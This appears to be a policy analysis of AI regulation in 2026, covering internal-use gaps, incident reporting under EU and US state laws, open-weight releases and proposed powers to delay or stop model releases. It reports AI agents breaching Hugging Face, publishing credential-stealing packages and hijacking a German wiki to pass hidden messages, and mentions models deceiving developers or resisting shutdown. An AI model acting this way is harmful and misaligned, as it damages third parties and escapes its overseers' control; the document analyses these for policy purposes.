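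Requiring approval before any internal use would create a new problem, because a regulator needs test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and this breach happened during such a test. Permission to run the test would have to depend on what the developer can show beforehand, such as how it isolates the agents and how quickly it can stop them.

### Which laws cover internal use

Kwon and Casper trace the gap to laws on ordinary products, which assume that a company finishes developing a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale.

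Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act probably doesn't require the breach to be reported, because the Act excludes research and testing. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. It covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and its explanatory text treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service. The Act could therefore cover a model that writes code for the company's engineers, but might not cover one that only takes tests. Even on this reading, the Commission would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

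OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal research institute LawAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol a more likely basis than Internal Model 1 for a duty to report it. The duty covers incidents to which a marketed model contributed "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement could extend the duty to Internal Model 1 as well. But Sol went on general release while the incident was under way, and a breach by the internal model alone might not have created a clear duty.

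The definition of "serious incident" is also uncertain. It includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software collection, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. MLex (2026) reports that by September, lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating to cover models still in testing.

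California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use. A large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively" or gives officials an independent way to check the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. LawAI adds that California receives summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a developer that investigates less has less to report.

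The state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the breach either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer would have to judge that risk before knowing whether it must report, but officials need the report to judge the risk themselves.

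Even a bill prompted by the breach might not cover a similar breach. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "structured testing". Internal Model 1 was not offered to anyone, and the breach began during a test.

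### Open weights and the White House exemption

Nobody can recall published weights, so a legal duty can constrain their release only if it applies before publication. The EU has such a duty for the most capable models, because its exemptions for open-source developers don't cover models with systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

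The White House's voluntary review reportedly exempts open models. The Blaze (2026), which relies on Axios's reporting, takes the exemption as a sign that officials strongly encourage developers of closed models to take part. The administration has not published the framework, so its reasons for the exemption are hard to assess.

One argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common capability index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If officials review the closed models, they will usually see a new ability before it appears in an open one, and can use the months between to fix vulnerable systems. An American review also couldn't stop a foreign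 company from publishing its weights, as the Chinese developer Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June.

A review could also be a heavy burden for a small developer. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the review framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest developers.

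The same four-month lag also supports an argument against the exemption. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to "soon" match the abilities its agents showed in July. When an open-source model does, its developer won't be able to add a filter to every copy, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Epoch's figure is an average for general capability, so an open model could catch up sooner in hacking. Even if officials know that an ability is coming, they won't know from that whether a particular open model has it.

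The case for reviewing open models is therefore strongest when a model can do more than those already freely available. A rule could exempt the others, which would spare most small developers from review. But officials would still need some test results before publication to tell which models qualify.

### When an update needs a new review

OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and that the message board let them pool their work. Neither adds to training computation, so a threshold based on training computation doesn't account for them. LawAI notes that public data don't show whether Internal Model 1 exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it was below the threshold, then regardless of the damage it did, SB 53's duty to report incidents would not have covered it.

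De Mooy points out that better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold but above the EU's. After three years it would take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ and fall below both. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a forum post, notes that changing the American thresholds requires new legislation, while the EU has more flexibility.

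LawAI's proposal would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, however much computation the model took to train. This would cover a small but capable model at OpenAI, but not a new company whose first powerful model took little computation to train.

Most models also change after release. In the EU, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines. The developer's duties continue across versions, so it can't escape them by relabeling an update, but it doesn't have to give a new notice for an update either. In California, a developer must publish a new report before releasing a "substantially modified" version, according to the California Legislature.

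The developer makes the first judgement in both places, and in California it also sets the criteria for a substantial modification in its own framework. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, even if the company classified each change as minor.

If a company modifies another company's model, the EU treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for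 GPAI Models*. The high threshold sensibly spares businesses these duties when they adapt a model to their own documents. But the danger of a change doesn't depend on how much computation it takes, and weakening a model's safeguards may take far less than teaching it new abilities.

Whether a partner preview counts as a release depends on the jurisdiction. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a preview for companies that use the model in their own work would normally count. The EU's duties depend on the model reaching the European market, so a preview limited to American partners would probably not trigger them. The White House's framework places its review before the partner preview, so a developer can't delay the review by calling a large preview a test.

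The table summarises how the EU and California treat these events.

| Event | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Coverage disputed | Confidential risk summaries |
| Preview for partners | Probably counts if it reaches the EU market | Normally counts as deployment |
| Further training by the developer | Same model; new assessment if the change is material | New report if substantially modified |
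| New tool, or more computation per answer | New assessment if the change is material | Depends on the developer's own criteria |

### Borders and short leads

A developer can comply with a country's law by not offering its product there, as Apple did with Siri AI on European iPhones. The law then affects who can use the model but not what it can do elsewhere. It has little effect even on who can use an open-weight model, because Europeans can still download the weights after the developer excludes the EU market. The exclusion does change who is legally responsible. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU, the original developer keeps its duties unless it has explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. LawAI suggests extending incident reporting to models that act within the EU even if nobody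 sells them there.

Delaying a release for review can also give foreign competitors time to catch up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A 30-day delay to an American release would use up about 14 percent of the average lead and 25 percent of the shortest. The Blaze warns that pauses could help China overtake the United States, but it also argues that Chinese developers copy American models and might slow down too. An American developer can keep working on its next model during a delay, so its lead in research may shrink less than its lead in products.

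Leads among all developers are much shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 61 percent of a seven-week lead, but it would have taken up only about 8 percent of GPT-4's lead, which Epoch AI says lasted about a year. The ten months that the FDA allows itself to review an ordinary drug is longer than six seven-week leads combined.

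The review may overlap with the company's own tests, so the 61 percent is not the share of sales a developer would lose. If every developer waits 30 days, each release moves back by the same amount and the typical leader keeps its seven-week lead. A developer loses sales when it has to wait and a rival does not, so exempting foreign or open models makes the review more costly for the developers it still covers.

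### Who would do the testing

A short review needs officials who can start work at once. Arnold and Llerena write that US states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security matters, though they give no staff numbers. The federal government relies partly on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have sent or promised staff. This help probably makes reviews faster, but it also makes officials dependent on the companies they are checking, as the FAA was on Boeing.

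PPC Land reports that the European Commission's research centre has set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models and assessing their risks. The EU AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, which could save American officials from repeating some of the work.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how long a review might take. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse events between 7 and 13 July. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, so studying one week of agents' behaviour may have taken longer than the White House allows for a whole review. Reconstructing an attack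 differs from testing a model before release, but a reviewer who found similar behaviour would have to understand it before deciding what to do.

Officials may also never hear about the behaviour that most needs investigating. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts in two months, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. A larger staff could follow up such reports more quickly, but officials would need access to developers' own records to find unreported incidents.

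## Would the powers proposed in 2026 bind, and what are the objections?

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and a British parliamentary committee proposed legal powers to delay or stop AI model releases. Most of the proposals followed the June directive that took Fable 5 offline, which officials issued without a law written for AI. None had become law by 1 December.

Similar proposals predate 2026. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a Senate bill that would have created an office to review models and banned the release of risky ones. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before a powerful model reaches the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier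 AI*. Their bill, as introduced in Congress, sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying.

### The main proposals

The American AI Security Act comes closest to an approval requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. Before first releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its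 deadline, a default that Congress abandoned for new chemicals in 2016.

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would impose no waiting period before release. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report before or at release, much as in California. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verifier that holds a federal licence. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether, with the developer's safeguards in place, its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. The developer would have to respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not itself require the developer to adopt them.

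The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be present or impending and meet the scale in California's definition of catastrophic risk (for example, more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident). An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. Defying it could bring penalties of $10 million a day, as much as the hypothetical developer from earlier sections earns from its model each day. A deliberate violation could bring ten years in prison.

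Anthropic's draft bill has similar harm thresholds, but a federal judge would make the decision, at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block certain releases and let developers challenge those decisions in court. A developer would then have to sue to release a blocked model, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government would have to sue to stop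 a release. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing, such as a model resisting a shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The developer could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power more broadly, as covering models that the government considers too dangerous.

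Read literally, the Kill Switch Act could also exclude a model in its first year on the market, because the Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The department could change this definition by rule.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no safety evidence before release, no power to restrict or halt a model, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. It also notes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction, so a British power to halt a model would mainly control what those companies offer in Britain.

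| Proposal | Wait before release | Who could stop a model | If officials do nothing | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or up to 60 | NSA, through its recommendations | Release after the deadline | Before two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Commerce Secretary | Release | Before House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Federal government | Not settled | In negotiation; no text by mid-September |
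| Anthropic's draft | None | Federal judge | Release | Private draft shared with Congress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Homeland Security, after an incident | Release | Before a House committee |
| UK committee's report | Evidence needed before release | Government | Not settled | Recommendations published 18 November |

Any of the American bills not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, according to Broadband Breakfast. LegiScan's record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no formal progress on that bill since its introduction on 23 July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead with her revised version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

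Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto bills they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) offers a voluntary alternative, in which the government would evaluate models only by agreement with their developers.

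### One model under three proposals

Suppose three of these proposals were law. On 1 March 2027, a very large developer has finished a model and plans to release it on 21 March. Testers report that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities and could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer replies that its filters block requests for such attacks and that the testers have exaggerated the damage.

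Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would decide. If it received the model on 1 March, its 30 days would end on 31 March, ten days after the planned release. An extension would give it until 30 April. If it recommended a stronger filter, the developer would generally have to add one before release, even if the developer still disagreed about the risk. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unchanged. Waiting until 30 April would delay the release by 40 days and cost the hypothetical developer $400 million. The developer could reduce both the delay and the cost by submitting the model earlier, but the NSA would then test a less finished version.

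Under the FRONTIER Act, if the verifier concluded on 1 March that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary would have no deadline for acting. If the Secretary did nothing, or if the verifier thought the risk was serious but not imminent, the developer could publish its report and release the model on 21 March.

Suppose instead that the Secretary issued a provisional order on 10 March, which would require only a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The order would expire by 24 April unless a final order replaced it. The developer could request a hearing by 20 March and would get a decision within 30 days, by 19 April at the latest. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing, but could appoint the person who conducts it. A final order issued on 19 April would last until 18 July, and the Secretary could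 renew it after making a new finding.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before 21 March to block the model's release. It would need evidence that the danger was near and that the damage would exceed $1 billion, the two points in dispute. If the judge refused or had not ruled by then, the developer could release the model.

All three proposals would therefore allow the release if officials did nothing, but they handle the disagreement differently. The American AI Security Act would make the developer satisfy the NSA. The FRONTIER Act would let an official stop the model first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's draft would not restrict the model until the government had proved its case. The Kill Switch Act would not help here, because the testers found the danger before any incident.

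The American AI Security Act is the most likely to change ordinary releases because it would require a review of every covered model. The other two proposals would rarely lead to an order, but they could still prompt developers to fix problems to keep a verifier from reporting them.

### Delay, and the race with China

Opponents of pre-release review worry most about what people lose while a useful model is delayed. After Britain's AI summit in 2023, the think-tank analysts Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar urged governments not to let safety initiatives slow the adoption of beneficial uses, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’ over*. The hypothetical developer's $400 million covers only its own lost sales and leaves out what a hospital or software company that needed the model would lose.

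Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lieu, he argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The British committee similarly argues that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

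Trust probably does matter to a bank or a water company, but Beall was defending a duty to build an off switch, which need not delay a launch. His argument does less to justify a 60-day review. A fixed deadline answers the objection more directly because it limits the possible loss, and letting the NSA clear a low-risk model after a few days would too.

The Blaze's warning about China is stronger for a longer review, since sixty days is about 28 percent of the average American lead. A developer could continue its research during the NSA review, but not under a FRONTIER Act order that suspended training or internal use.

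Gottheimer argues that national security is itself a reason to examine models before release. He has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. The bill would reduce the government's exposure to those models without slowing the companies that make them.

Delays can also disadvantage one American company against another. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta offered in the U.S. Congress (2026) would exempt developers from antitrust law when they coordinate a delay to reduce security risks. Developers could then delay voluntarily with less risk of losing ground to each other, but they could also abuse the exemption to limit competition, and their Chinese rivals would not have to join.

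### Large companies and small ones

Like the White House's secret framework, a compulsory review could favour the biggest developers, because a company with hundreds of lawyers and safety researchers can prepare a submission more easily than a new company.

To address this objection, the bills exempt smaller companies from their most expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a licensed verifier only for developers with billions in revenue. But its basic reporting requirement applies regardless of revenue, so a start-up that trained one very large model would have to publish a report.

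Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* records another reply, from a speaker in a British parliamentary debate on AI. The speaker said that Britain held back from regulating the internet to encourage innovation, and large companies took over most of it anyway. The example shows that leaving an industry alone doesn't guarantee competition, but not that a licensing system would protect small developers. The details of the threshold matter more than the general argument on either side.

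Anthropic's draft deserves particular scrutiny because the law would regulate Anthropic itself. Requiring the government to win in court first would protect the company from another sudden order. The rule would also protect its competitors and may be good policy, but Congress should not assume that Anthropic's interests match the public's.

### Political misuse

Trahan criticised the company-by-company decisions behind the Fable 5 directive, and a permanent stop power could make such decisions easier. An administration might threaten a developer that had criticised it, or let a friendly company release a similar model.

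The FRONTIER Act contains several protections against this. An order would have to describe the danger and state what would end it. The Secretary would have to send it to Congress within three days and publish any final order, with redactions if necessary. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the bill's procedure as the "exclusive means" of imposing such a restriction.

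These protections have two weaknesses. First, the developer generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary made it final, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A poorly justified order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, two and a half times as long as Fable 5's suspension. Second, an official who wanted to use export controls could cite a different danger, such as a foreign government learning from the model, and argue that the exclusivity rule didn't apply.

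Anthropic's draft offers better protection because a judge would hear the government's evidence before the government could take the model down. But a hearing takes time, and if a model were about to help someone attack a power grid, officials might need to act within hours, as they did in June. One compromise would be to let officials stop a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

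### Tests that make mistakes

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that anyone could yet measure that risk.

Even a fairly good test would stop many safe models if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it flagged would be safe.

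Supporters can reply that a developer releasing a model without review relies on equally immature tests and has more to gain from a favourable result. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviewers. The FRONTIER Act tries to keep the tests up to date, since a verifier could lose its licence if technical progress made its methods obsolete.

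How accurate a test needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. A test whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth using if each one leads only to a week of further testing or an extra filter, but officials need much better evidence to impose a three-month ban. This supports starting with the NSA's power to recommend changes and reserving bans for cases that a second group of testers has confirmed.

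### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that he shouldn't need an export licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision did not become binding precedent.

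A developer could make a similar argument about publishing a model's weights. That argument would be harder to make about a model that customers use through an app, because the government would be restricting a commercial service. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which are also the releases a regulator most needs to stop in advance.

The government could reply that weights do much more than communicate ideas. In 2001 another appeals court treated computer code as speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did. In 1979 a judge also temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

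If courts did treat model weights as speech, a law's procedure for blocking a release could decide whether they uphold it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof. Of the proposals, Anthropic's draft best fits these conditions. A 60-day wait that ends only when the developer satisfies the NSA would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

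### Too weak or too late

Other critics think the proposals do too little. When Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft in June, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called its limits on state law a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk but said it did too little to keep Americans safe. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

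The FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits, but would still replace the main duties in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. It also dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as odd, because the bill creates a confidential channel through which employees could report incidents. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter rules, which addresses the complaint about state laws.

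Timing is a harder problem. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could go six months between regular reports, during which a developer might release several models. If verifiers found that new abilities had invalidated an earlier conclusion, they would have to send an extra report within seven days, but they might not notice in time. The Secretary also couldn't act until a catastrophic risk was present or impending. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Secretary could act before such harm occurred, but officials would have no past case to guide them.

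None of these stop powers could recall an open-weight model, and Rep. Lieu's office says his bill doesn't cover such models. The FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from publishing weights, but only if the Secretary acted before publication. The British committee accounts for this by separately calling for safeguards on irreversible releases.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for a narrower power to halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

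A pause would cover dangers that arise before release and would not depend on an official spotting an emergency. But the government would have to decide which research to stop, and the superintelligence bill's definition includes the ability to accelerate AI research, which current models may already have. Supporters of a narrower power can also argue that it has a better chance of becoming law while Trump is president. That is a reason to pass the narrower power first, but it doesn't show that the power would be enough.
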